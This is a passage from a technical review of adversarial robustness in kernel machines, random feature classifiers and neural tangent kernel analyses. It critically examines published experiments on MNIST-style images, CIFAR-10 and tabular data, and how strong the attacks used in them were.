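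Smith and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. They set the confidence thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outputs on the training data. With a fixed probability threshold, heavy regularisation could make a model seem robust only because it flattens the output until no input reaches the threshold.

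The smallest example has two clusters of points in three dimensions. Moving between the thresholds requires changing the output by 3.97. Perturbing two coordinates can provably change it by at most 3.94, so a successful attacker has to perturb all three. The largest change in a million trial perturbations of two coordinates was 3.49, so the maximum for two coordinates lies between 3.49 and 3.94.

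For a Gaussian process classifier trained on 100 images of MNIST 3s and 5s, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, the lower bound on the number of pixels that must change to produce an adversarial example was three. For logistic regression, which is linear in the pixels, it was two. Smith and colleagues also report higher accuracy for the Gaussian process, at over 80 per cent against about 70. That advantage is less certain, because a logistic regression with different regularisation reaches 84.5 per cent on the same task elsewhere in the paper.

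The bound becomes looser as the number of training examples grows because it adds up the worst cases of more kernel terms. For full-size MNIST images of zeros and ones, Smith and colleagues therefore replaced 1,000 training images with four artificial inputs chosen to give a similar function. Some of the resulting classifiers provably required changes to dozens of pixels to change their predictions. They also applied the method to data on creditworthiness, spam and forged banknotes, where attackers are more likely to control only a few features than to alter all of them slightly.

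### Do more random features help or hurt?

The robustness of a random feature classifier might also depend on its number of features. A model is overparametrised if it has more adjustable coefficients than training examples. Theoretical and measured results appear to conflict on whether overparametrisation makes a random feature model easier to attack.

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the expected worst-case squared error on new inputs in one setting. The inputs are vectors of d independent normal variables, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is a weighted sum of N random features, each of which projects the input onto a random direction and sets negative values to a constant. Training on n examples minimises the squared error under the worst l2 perturbation of each input.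 The formula applies in the limit as N, n and d grow in fixed proportions, and it closely matched simulations with d = 100 and n = 300.

With almost no perturbation, the error peaks when N equals n and is lowest with infinitely many features. With small budgets, a finite number of features is often best. For example, in the noiseless case with three examples per dimension, the error eventually rises with N for budgets up to 0.5. With budgets of 1 or more, it rises to a peak beyond N = n and then falls, but never drops below the error of a model that always predicts zero. "More features hurt" is therefore a fair summary of the overall comparison, but it doesn't hold over every range of N.

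The larger budgets are severe in this setting. The target has a standard deviation of 1 before noise, and a perturbation of length 1 can change its true value by 1, but the error is still measured against the original label. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the true linear function would have a worst-case error of 2.63, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. Robustness here partly means ignoring changes that should change the answer, whereas image classification budgets are meant to leave the true class unchanged.

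Yadav and colleagues measured the opposite trend on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained Gaussian random feature classifiers on unperturbed images, with 10,000 to 60,000 features. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features under both projected gradient descent and SPSA attacks, whether the training loss was cross-entropy or squared. With Laplacian random features, robust accuracy rose with the number of features under the cross-entropy loss but varied erratically under the squared loss. Gradient masking makes the gradient-based figures for the Laplacian classifiers unreliable.

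Yadav and colleagues conclude that their results call the practical validity of the theory into question, and suggest that its assumption about evenly spread features makes it too pessimistic. But the two settings differ in much more than that:

| | Hassani and Javanmard | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On worst-case perturbations | On unperturbed images |
| Task | Regression on a linear target | Classification of images |
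| Measure | Worst-case squared error | Share of correct classes under attack |
| Features | Clipped random projections | Random waves |
| Penalty on coefficients | Vanishingly small | Tuned |

The range of N differs too. The standard training sets hold 60,000 images each, so if the ten-class classifiers used most of them, even the largest had only about as many features as examples. Most of the measured rise in robustness would then lie outside the overparametrised range, where features outnumber examples. The tests on pairs of classes do reach that range, since they use up to 20,000 features and about 12,000 training images per pair. Robustness was also higher in these tests with 20,000 features than with 5,000.

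The measured rise may occur because adding features brings the classifier closer to the Gaussian kernel machine it approximates and improves clean accuracy along with robust accuracy. At 50,000 features, the approximation may still reduce robustness somewhat. On FashionMNIST at 8/255, the Gaussian SVM kept 50.7 per cent accuracy, about 8 percentage points more than the random feature classifier, although their clean accuracies were nearly equal. Their different losses may account for part of the gap.

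Other theory suggests that more parameters can improve robustness. Hassani and Javanmard cite a result that a model with few parameters must have a steep slope somewhere if it fits its training data exactly, and that this minimum steepness falls as parameters are added. They reply that a robust model need not fit its training data exactly. Neither argument predicts the results for the ordinarily trained image classifiers. Repeating the measurements with adversarial training, and with many more features than images, would test the theory more directly.

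## Are kernel machines harder to attack than neural networks?

Two comparisons of kernel machines with neural networks seem to reach conflicting conclusions. In a 2021 MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang found that the two kinds of model are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues at IIT Bombay concluded in a November 2026 preprint that kernel machines are natively more robust, meaning without any training against attacks. Their measurements support this for simple images and fairly large perturbations, but less consistently than their summary suggests.

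Both conclusions could be true, since two models can fail in similar ways even if one needs a larger perturbation to do so. Wang also found theoretical evidence that clean accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. He therefore recommends aiming for robustness explicitly, either by optimising for it or by choosing a suitable family of models. Kernel machines might be such a family.

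### Earlier tests on related networks

An earlier paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested the same idea on a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a class by a Gaussian function of the distance to a learned centre. Such a network resembles a Gaussian kernel machine with very few examples. Under the fast gradient sign attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of MNIST digits, compared with 89.4 per cent for a maxout network, a common type of neural network at the time.

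The paper calls RBF networks naturally immune, but only because they have low confidence when they misclassify perturbed images. Average confidence was 60.6 per cent on unperturbed images and 1.2 per cent on misclassified perturbed images. The error rate on perturbed images was still 55.4 per cent, so without a reject option the networks are not immune in the usual sense.

The same experiments give one measure of whether models fail in similar ways. When the RBF network and the maxout network both misclassified an image perturbed to fool the maxout network, they assigned it to the same wrong class 54.3 per cent of the time. For a linear classifier and the maxout network, the figure was 84.6 per cent. With nine possible wrong classes, both figures are far above chance.

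*Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) made a stronger claim. It reported that networks built from a variant of RBF units kept accuracies well over 90 per cent under attacks that left ordinary networks below 2 per cent. Training used pseudo-gradients in place of the true gradients, so the result of a gradient attack may depend on which kind the attacker uses. Neither paper tested a kernel machine that stores its training examples.

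### How the 2026 study compared the models

Yadav and colleagues tested ridge regression, SVMs and logistic regression, each with a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. They compared these with fully connected networks and with LeNet, a small convolutional network that scans an image with learned filters. The main tests used FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, three sets of small greyscale images with ten classes each.

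They tuned the ordinarily trained models for clean accuracy, so any robustness in these models is a by-product. They searched over the length scale and penalty for ridge regression and the SVMs, the length scale and learning rate for logistic regression, and the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay for the fully connected networks.

The study also includes networks trained on perturbed images, with l-infinity budgets of 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST. All models were then tested against projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoPGD attacks with l-infinity budgets of up to 55/255, and against similar attacks with l2 budgets.

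### Accuracy on whole test sets

The table gives accuracies in per cent under PGD. The authors added WideResNet, a much larger convolutional network, to check whether LeNet was too small for a fair comparison.

| Model | FashionMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
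| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

The clearest evidence for the paper's conclusion is on FashionMNIST. LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression have almost the same clean accuracy, but under perturbations of size 8/255, ridge regression's accuracy is 39 percentage points higher.

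The results on KMNIST are more mixed. At 8/255, both networks outperform every kernel machine in the table. At 20/255, the Laplacian machines are ahead of LeNet, but the Gaussian SVM is still 8 points behind LeNet. These results don't fit the paper's statement that SVMs with either kernel outperform LeNet on the ten-class problems.

On QMNIST, LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression both keep about 96 per cent accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 32/255, ridge regression keeps 61.8 per cent and LeNet 35.5 per cent. The budget therefore affects how much more robust one model is than the other, and sometimes which one is more robust.

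WideResNet loses accuracy faster than LeNet as the perturbation budget grows, and the paper concludes that network size does not explain the advantage of ridge regression. That conclusion is reasonable at large budgets, but on KMNIST, WideResNet is more robust than LeNet up to 12/255, so a larger network is not always more fragile.

### The result at 40/255 on KMNIST

The study's most striking result is that Gaussian logistic regression keeps 73.4 per cent accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation size of 40/255. This compares with 28.0 per cent for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1 per cent for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5 per cent for Gaussian ridge regression.

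The comparison with the trained networks is indirect because they were trained against perturbations of up to 16/255 but tested against perturbations of up to 40/255. A network trained at 40/255 might do better on this test but lose some clean accuracy.

The other kernel machines don't share this robustness. Laplacian logistic regression keeps only 12.5 per cent at the same budget, so the logistic loss isn't enough by itself. Neither is the Gaussian kernel, since the Gaussian SVM keeps only 16.2 per cent according to the main text, or 3.9 per cent under PGD according to a table in the appendix. According to the preprint, the reported figures are the lower of two white-box results, which makes the 16.2 per cent hard to explain. The discrepancy is in the first version, dated 6 November 2026.

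Logistic regression also has a lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version reaches 87.0 per cent, 3.6 points below LeNet, but it leads LeNet by 45 points at a perturbation size of 8/255. The loss is small compared with the gain, but it still complicates the comparison, because a slow decline in accuracy is only impressive if the accuracy was high to begin with. A model that assigns every image to the same class is right 10 per cent of the time on ten equally common classes, and no attack can lower that.

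Under l2 attacks, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as networks trained against l2 perturbations of length 1. If this robustness is real, the kernel method achieves it with much less training time. Training on FashionMNIST took about 30 seconds, while adversarial training took 12 minutes for LeNet and 15 for the fully connected network.

### Pairs of classes and single images

Because an average over ten classes can hide large differences between them, Yadav and colleagues trained separate models for each of the 45 pairs of classes in each dataset. As the budget grew, the kernel machines were more robust than the networks in most pairs, under both l-infinity and l2 attacks. For T-shirts against bags in FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points ahead of the fully connected network at a budget of 20/255.

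These two-class results weaken the objection about clean accuracy, because logistic regression usually matched the networks' clean accuracy, and at larger budgets it was more robust than all the other ordinarily trained models.

The third analysis compares two models on one image at a time. For each image, bisection gives an estimate of the smallest successful l-infinity budget against each model, and the estimate for kernel logistic regression is divided by the estimate for the other model. A ratio of 2 means the attacker needs twice the budget to fool the kernel machine. The analysis covers 388 images from FashionMNIST, 423 from KMNIST and 479 from QMNIST.

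The median ratio was nearly 2 against both adversarially trained networks on KMNIST and above 1 against both on QMNIST. A version of logistic regression trained against perturbations, covered in a later section, was the most robust model in this test.

This shows that the advantage isn't confined to a few images, but it isn't an independent check on the attack. If AutoPGD overestimated the kernel machine's value by a factor of two but estimated the network's correctly, a ratio of 2 would reflect no real difference.

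### Photographs and tabular data

The advantage is smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the experiments used five pairs of classes, each pairing an animal with a vehicle. The kernel machines beat the fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under l2 attacks and more robust under l-infinity attacks. The discussion section nevertheless describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

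On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, Laplacian ridge regression and the fully connected network were about equally robust. A recursive feature machine, which learns to reweight the input directions, was more robust than both.

The tabular datasets cover phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and adults' incomes. The next table gives accuracies in per cent after an attack that repairs records to satisfy each dataset's rules. Each cell lists the fully connected network first and kernel ridge regression second.

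| Dataset | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8 / 92.6 | 42.0 / 31.1 | 38.1 / 36.8 | 31.5 / 32.2 |
| Bank marketing | 87.8 / 89.7 | 84.3 / 85.7 | 80.8 / 85.6 | 64.6 / 85.9 |
| Adult income | 84.3 / 72.4 | 64.2 / 51.2 | 61.3 / 45.4 | 60.0 / 40.0 |

Ridge regression is more robust than the neural network on the bank data at every perturbation budget. On the phishing data it is less robust at the two smaller budgets, so the paper's claim that kernel machines are more robust there holds only for the recursive feature machine. The network is clearly more robust on the income data, an exception the paper acknowledges and leaves for future work.

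These percentages need some caution because each covers only the records that satisfied the rules at that stage of the attack. On the bank data, the network's accuracy rises from 87.8 to 90.3 per cent after the smallest perturbations, before any repair. An attack cannot raise accuracy above its clean value on a fixed set of records, so the set must have changed.

### Smoothness, length scale and penalty

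Robustness varies so much among kernel machines that the kernel's settings clearly matter. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016), an earlier study of spam and malicious PDF files, found the choice of kernel crucial. Changing the kernel's parameters and penalizing one kind of error more than the other improved security further and produced functions that enclosed the legitimate data more tightly.

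Yadav and colleagues varied one setting of kernel ridge regression at a time and attacked each resulting model with PGD. In their Matérn tests, they kept the length scale and the penalty fixed, and less smooth kernels were more robust on every dataset except FashionMNIST.

Fixing the length scale does not quite isolate smoothness, because the two machines also differ in how much weight they give to distant examples. At a distance of one length scale, the Laplacian similarity is 0.37 and the Gaussian similarity is 0.61. With the logistic loss, the order of the kernels reversed, and the Gaussian machine was more robust overall. The effect of smoothness therefore depends on the loss.

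Shorter length scales made the Laplacian kernel more robust at larger perturbation budgets, but could also lower its clean accuracy. The effect of shortening the length scale varied more between datasets for the Gaussian kernel. Part of the robustness gain may be gradient masking, as with the SVMs of Han and Rubinstein (2018), since PGD was the only attack tested.

The ridge penalty λ made little difference until it was large. Large values improved robustness to larger perturbations on the three greyscale datasets, but not consistently on SVHN, and they reduced clean accuracy. A possible explanation comes from the equation for the coefficients, (K + λI)a = y. When λ is much larger than the entries and eigenvalues of the Gram matrix K, the solution is close to a = y/λ, so all training examples have equal weight and the machine compares total similarities to the two classes. Such a function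 can't fit fine distinctions between examples, so it may lose some useful detail along with some that attacks easily exploit.

### Would a stronger attack close the gap?

Both white-box attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss. This loss converts the class outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, and equals −log p_y for the correct class y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient with respect to the input:

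−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇zᵢ

If the probability of the correct class, p_y, is close to 1, the loss saturates and its gradient can round to exactly zero. Multiplying every output by a large constant causes this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which nearly all the gradient entries were zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack much more effective.

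Saturation could make either side of the comparison look too robust. It is unlikely in ridge regression, because training pulls the outputs towards fixed targets. If the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, and the machine hits these targets exactly, then p_y is only 0.23 and the gradient doesn't vanish. But the nine rivals all have the same weight, 0.085, so the attack pushes them all up at once instead of concentrating on the one that is easiest to reach. This could weaken the attack even without saturation. In logistic regression, saturation depends on how large the outputs have become, and an evaluator could check for it by dividing all the coefficients and offsets by a constant and repeating the attack.

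The study's black-box check is SPSA, which estimates the gradient from a model's outputs. According to the appendix, the check covered all the main kernel machines, the ordinary networks and all three greyscale datasets. However, the tables for Gaussian logistic regression include only FashionMNIST and QMNIST, and omit KMNIST, where the model's figure of 73.4 per cent most needs checking.

The authors infer that the full kernel machines have no gradient masking because SPSA gets weaker results than PGD. But each SPSA estimate averages only 16 random sign patterns, or 32 for logistic regression. On a 784-pixel image, the error in each estimated slope is typically five to seven times as large as the slope itself. With errors that large, SPSA would probably do worse than PGD even if gradient masking caused PGD to miss many perturbations.

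A fuller test is available. AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein assembled, has four parts, and Yadav and colleagues used only AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. The other three are:

- AutoPGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that saturation cannot affect in the same way. It takes the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs, and reverses the sign. Multiplying all outputs by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The suite uses a version that aims at nine other classes in turn, so the attack no longer spreads its effort over all the rivals.
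- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which searches for a small perturbation that reaches the boundary, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that gradient masking does not affect it, because it uses no gradient.

The choice of loss can change measured robustness considerably. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks and found that average robust accuracy under AutoPGD was 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy and 48.5 per cent with DLR. A correction of that size would not close the 39-point gap on FashionMNIST, but individual models can differ far more, and all 43 networks were trained for robustness. An evaluator of Gaussian machines should also try attacks designed for kernels, such as Han and Rubinstein's quotient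 attack.

The first limitation Yadav and colleagues name is that attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are. They consider this unlikely because they expect kernel machines to have a smooth loss surface, on which gradient attacks work well. That expectation is reasonable for a Gaussian kernel with moderate precision, but less convincing for a Gaussian kernel with high precision or for the sharply peaked Laplacian kernel.

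The paper also notes that its experiments covered only l2 and l-infinity perturbations on images, that its datasets were simple enough for kernel machines to be competitive, and that it does not prove kernel machines are more robust. It suggests studying the attacker's loss surface directly, along with the confidence of kernel machines on perturbed images.

### What a real gap would show

If the FashionMNIST result survived stronger attacks, it would show that ordinary training can produce a classifier about as accurate as LeNet on these images, but with a decision boundary much farther from them. The data alone could not then explain why LeNet is so easy to fool.

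One possible explanation is that the models use different patterns. Some researchers attribute adversarial perturbations to patterns that predict the class but that a small change can erase or reverse. A standard Gaussian or Laplacian kernel depends only on the total distance between two images, so a faint pattern hardly affects any single similarity, whereas a network can learn filters that amplify it. One of Yadav and colleagues' results for recursive feature machines fits this account. On SVHN, learning which input directions matter made a Gaussian machine less accurate than its original fixed kernel under perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255.

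Other results fit it less well. Gaussian ridge regression and Gaussian logistic regression both measure similarity by total distance, yet they differ by 61 points on KMNIST at 40/255. At that budget, Gaussian ridge regression differs from an ordinary LeNet by only about 8 points. The kernel alone therefore cannot explain Gaussian logistic regression's robustness.

The compared models differ in loss, training procedure and regularisation, as well as in how they represent images. Logistic regression had a tuned learning rate, whereas ridge regression had a tuned penalty. If training stopped while the logistic regression coefficients were still small, the effect could resemble that of a large ridge penalty, with lower clean accuracy and higher robustness. The study doesn't test this.

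To separate these causes, researchers could train networks and kernel machines with the same loss and compare versions with equal clean accuracy. They could also include a kernel machine that uses the neural tangent kernel, which reflects a network's architecture but keeps its features fixed during training. If that machine were as easy to fool as the network, learned features could not be the main reason for the network's fragility.

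## Which components of the learned function does a perturbation exploit?

A kernel machine's output is a sum over the training examples, so we can divide the effect of a perturbation among them. We can also write the output as a sum over the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which separates the slowly changing parts of the function from the steep ones. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this second sum to study which parts of a wide neural network's prediction are easy to attack. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to treat the network as a kernel machine.

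### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network computes an output f(x; w) from an input x and a long list of weights w. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights shows how the output at x responds to each weight. The attacks in earlier sections used a different gradient, taken with respect to the input. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their weight gradients:

Θ(x, z) = ⟨∇_w f(x; w), ∇_w f(z; w)⟩

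A small training step on z moves the weights along the weight gradient at z, so it changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, z). Two inputs are similar under this kernel if training on one also changes the output at the other.

In most networks the weights change a lot during training, and the kernel changes with them. In the lazy regime, where the network is very wide and the training steps are small, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant. Training with the squared loss then gives the same function as kernel regression with Θ, apart from the random function that the network computes before training. This kernel depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, not on the data.

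Tsilivis and Kempe used a two-layer network in which only the first layer learns. Its NTK has a short formula,

Θ(x, z) = (1/2 − θ/(2π))⟨x, z⟩

where θ is the angle between x and z in radians.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the theory's requirements as infinite width, extra scaling factors in the network, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time, and weights that stay near their initial values. With cross-entropy loss, the outputs can grow without limit and move the weights out of the lazy regime. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kernel still stays constant if training regularises the weights or, without regularisation, if the targets give every class a positive probability, which ordinary labels do not. Tsilivis and Kempe trained their wide networks with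 the squared loss, so the older theory covers them.

### One spectral feature for each eigenvector

An eigenvector v of the Gram matrix K is a list of n numbers, one for each training example. Multiplying v by K only rescales it, so Kv = μv, where μ is the eigenvalue. When v has norm 1, μ equals the sum of vᵢvⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j, so it is large when similar examples have entries of the same sign and small when examples that are nearly identical by the kernel's measure have entries of opposite signs.

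Kernel regression without a penalty has the coefficients a = K⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels. Writing y as a combination of the n eigenvectors splits the prediction into n functions, f = f⁽¹⁾ + … + f⁽ⁿ⁾, with

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (⟨vᵢ, y⟩/μᵢ) · Σⱼ vᵢⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

These functions are the spectral features. Tsilivis and Kempe defined them for the NTK, but the algebra holds for any kernel. Unlike a pixel or a word count, a spectral feature can depend on every coordinate of the input and on every training example.

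Since the spectral features sum to f, their gradients sum to the gradient of f. The effect of a perturbation of any size also splits exactly:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σᵢ [f⁽ⁱ⁾(x + δ) − f⁽ⁱ⁾(x)]

Tsilivis and Kempe prove a similar formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, where each part has an extra weight that depends on x and its label. A sign attack's perturbation does not split this way, because the sign function is not linear.

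The running example has only one nonzero spectral feature, because its coefficients, +1 and −1, are a multiple of a single eigenvector. We therefore add two training examples just above the original two, at (0, 0.2) and (2, 0.2), both labeled +1. The examples on the right, (2, 0) and (2, 0.2), now nearly coincide but have opposite labels. With g = 0.5 and no penalty, the machine has four spectral features. The table shows how they change when an attacker moves the input (2, 0.2) down by 0.2. Slopes are measured along the second coordinate.

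| Signs in the eigenvector | Eigenvalue | RKHS norm | Slope at (2, 0.2) | Value at (2, 0.2) | Value at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2.25 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left against right | 1.71 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lower against upper | 0.022 | 6.67 | 4.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| One diagonal against the other | 0.017 | 7.64 | 4.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Whole function f | – | 10.19 | 9.90 | 1 | −1 |

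All four features have the same magnitude at both inputs, but the two with small eigenvalues change sign, which accounts for the entire fall in f from 1 to −1. Halfway between the two inputs, at (2, 0.1), these two features and f are all zero, so a downward perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 is enough to change the class.

### Why small eigenvalues allow fragility

The RKHS norm of each spectral feature follows from its coefficients, which are ⟨vᵢ, y⟩/μᵢ times the entries of vᵢ. Putting them into the formula for the norm gives

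‖f⁽ⁱ⁾‖ = |⟨vᵢ, y⟩|/√μᵢ

If |⟨vᵢ, y⟩| is 1, a feature with an eigenvalue of 100 has a norm of 0.1, and a feature with an eigenvalue of 0.01 has a norm of 10. A function's norm limits how much it can change between two inputs, so the limit for the second feature is a hundred times as high.

Whether a large norm makes a classifier fragile depends on the size of its output. Over the training examples, the root mean square of f⁽ⁱ⁾ is |⟨vᵢ, y⟩|/√n. Dividing the norm by this typical output gives √(n/μᵢ), which doesn't depend on the labels. With 10,000 training examples, the ratio is 10 for an eigenvalue of 100 and 1,000 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. The feature with the smaller eigenvalue could therefore lose its typical output over a much shorter distance, but we can't tell from the norm whether it does.

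Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, later proved a bound for NTK features. If the gradient of the kernel changes at a limited rate, a perturbation of bounded size changes a spectral feature by at most an amount proportional to 1/μᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's eigenvalue. They checked this on a one-layer linear model with 1,000 random training points in 100 dimensions and found that features with large eigenvalues moved less.

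Singh and colleagues present the result as a proof that the robust features are among those with the largest eigenvalues. It proves only that those features cannot change much. The result is an upper limit, so it cannot show that the features with the smallest eigenvalues do change. It also doesn't compare the change in a feature with the feature's own size. Singh and colleagues leave the connection to deep networks for future work.

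A ridge penalty λ weakens the steep features, which have small eigenvalues, because it multiplies each spectral feature by μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), where μᵢ is the feature's eigenvalue. With λ = 1, a feature with eigenvalue 100 keeps 99 per cent of its size, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 1 per cent. This may partly explain why large penalties made the kernel machines of Yadav and colleagues more robust on greyscale images, though less accurate on unperturbed ones.

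Stopping gradient training early has a similar effect. After time t with learning rate η, a wide network has fitted the fraction 1 − exp(−ημᵢt) of the feature with eigenvalue μᵢ. It fits half of a feature with eigenvalue 100 ten thousand times sooner than half of one with eigenvalue 0.01. Slowly changing features have larger eigenvalues, so the network fits them first.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse early stopping for regression. Their adversarial risk is the average of the worst squared error when an attacker can move a test input X by a distance of up to r. It compares the estimate at the moved input with the true function at X. For a target with smoothness s in d dimensions, the best possible risk is of the order

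r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The second term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but the first does not, because the true function can change within a distance of r.

NTK networks reach this rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits every noisy label exactly, the adversarial risk diverges. Hou and colleagues prove that it also diverges for a special estimator that fits every label exactly, even though the estimator's error on unperturbed inputs tends to zero. These results are consistent with the account of steep features that training fits late, but they concern regression in the lazy regime and don't test individual spectral features.

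### Useful features and robust features

A steep feature may still help to predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this possibility the centre of their explanation of adversarial perturbations. They define a feature φ as any function from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of ±1, they distinguish the following:

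- A feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive, so that it correlates with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has made y·φ(x + δ) as low as the budget allows for each input.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second.

Training for accuracy alone does not favor robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models therefore learn both robust and non-robust features, and that attackers exploit the non-robust ones.

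"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs with apparently wrong labels. Each training image was perturbed slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and was then relabelled as that class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". New networks trained on these images classified 63.3 per cent of unmodified test images correctly when the classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. Accuracy was 43.7 per cent when a fixed rule determined the new label from the original class. In that version, the visible content of an image consistently pointed to the wrong class, so the networks must have learned something predictive from the perturbations.

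Ilyas and colleagues also report two qualifications by other researchers. Goh found that robust features contributed a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not exploit non-robust features, and a network cannot learn to classify normal images from them. Non-robust features therefore explain some adversarial perturbations, but not necessarily all.

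These experiments reveal the features only indirectly, through what a new network can learn. Spectral features have explicit formulas, so Tsilivis and Kempe could test them one at a time. They replaced the correlations in the definitions with accuracies. A feature is useful if it predicts the class more often than always guessing the most common one. They measure its robustness by its accuracy under attack and count any value clearly above zero as robust. This standard is lenient, since a feature with 30 per cent accuracy under attack counts as robust even on a two-class task where guessing gives 50 per cent.

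### Tests on digits, cars and planes

Tsilivis and Kempe computed spectral features for fully connected networks of five depths and convolutional networks of two depths. The tasks were classifying the ten MNIST digits and separating cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They measured the accuracy of each of the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues on held-out images, both without an attack and under a one-step sign attack on that feature alone.

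The features at the very top of the spectrum tended to be robust. Many of the others beat chance on unperturbed images but had almost no accuracy under attack, so these kernel machines rely on useful, non-robust features. This may overcount the robust features, because a stronger attack might defeat more of them. The results differed little between architectures. Each feature alone is a weak classifier. In Tsilivis and Kempe's plots, the most accurate reach about 80 per cent when distinguishing cars from planes and at most about 30 per cent when classifying the ten digits.

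Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the gradient of each feature at a given image to see what the feature responds to. For one photograph of a car, the top five features looked similar across seven kernels. They interpret the fourth as the dominant colour and the fifth as horizontal edges. The useful, non-robust features looked like random noise. These descriptions come from looking at gradients, and the paper reports no test of them, such as changing the colour of a car and measuring the fourth feature.

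*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier obtained robust features from eigenvectors, without labels or a network. Each image is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two images if their distance is below a threshold. The method gives each image a number so that the numbers of joined images differ as little as possible, while keeping the mean at zero and the variance fixed. These numbers form the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges. Slowly changing features have small eigenvalues in the Laplacian but large ones in a Gram matrix.

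Garg and colleagues bound how far these numbers can change when every image moves by up to ε. The bound is small if shifting the distance threshold by 2ε in either direction barely affects the second eigenvalue, and if the second and third eigenvalues are far apart. Two tight, well-separated clusters satisfy both conditions. All images in a cluster then have the same number, which small perturbations do not change.

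They also prove a partial converse. If any function of the data is robust, the spectral feature is robust too, but to smaller perturbations and by a margin that depends on the graph. So if the spectral feature fails badly enough, no robust feature exists for that dataset. In practice, the dataset would often have to be extremely large for the result to be informative.

Garg and colleagues weighted the edges between MNIST images by a Gaussian kernel with g = 0.1 and trained a linear classifier on 20 eigenvectors. Under large enough perturbations, this spectral classifier was more accurate than an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer. The comparison favours the spectral classifier, because they computed the perturbations on the network and transferred them. Attacking the spectral classifier directly required too much computation, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might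 lower its accuracy.

A second test depends less on the attack on that classifier. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, Garg and colleagues compared their bound with the error of an adversarially trained network under attack. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier. This is modest evidence that the geometry of a dataset affects how robust a classifier trained on it can be.

### Keeping only the robust features

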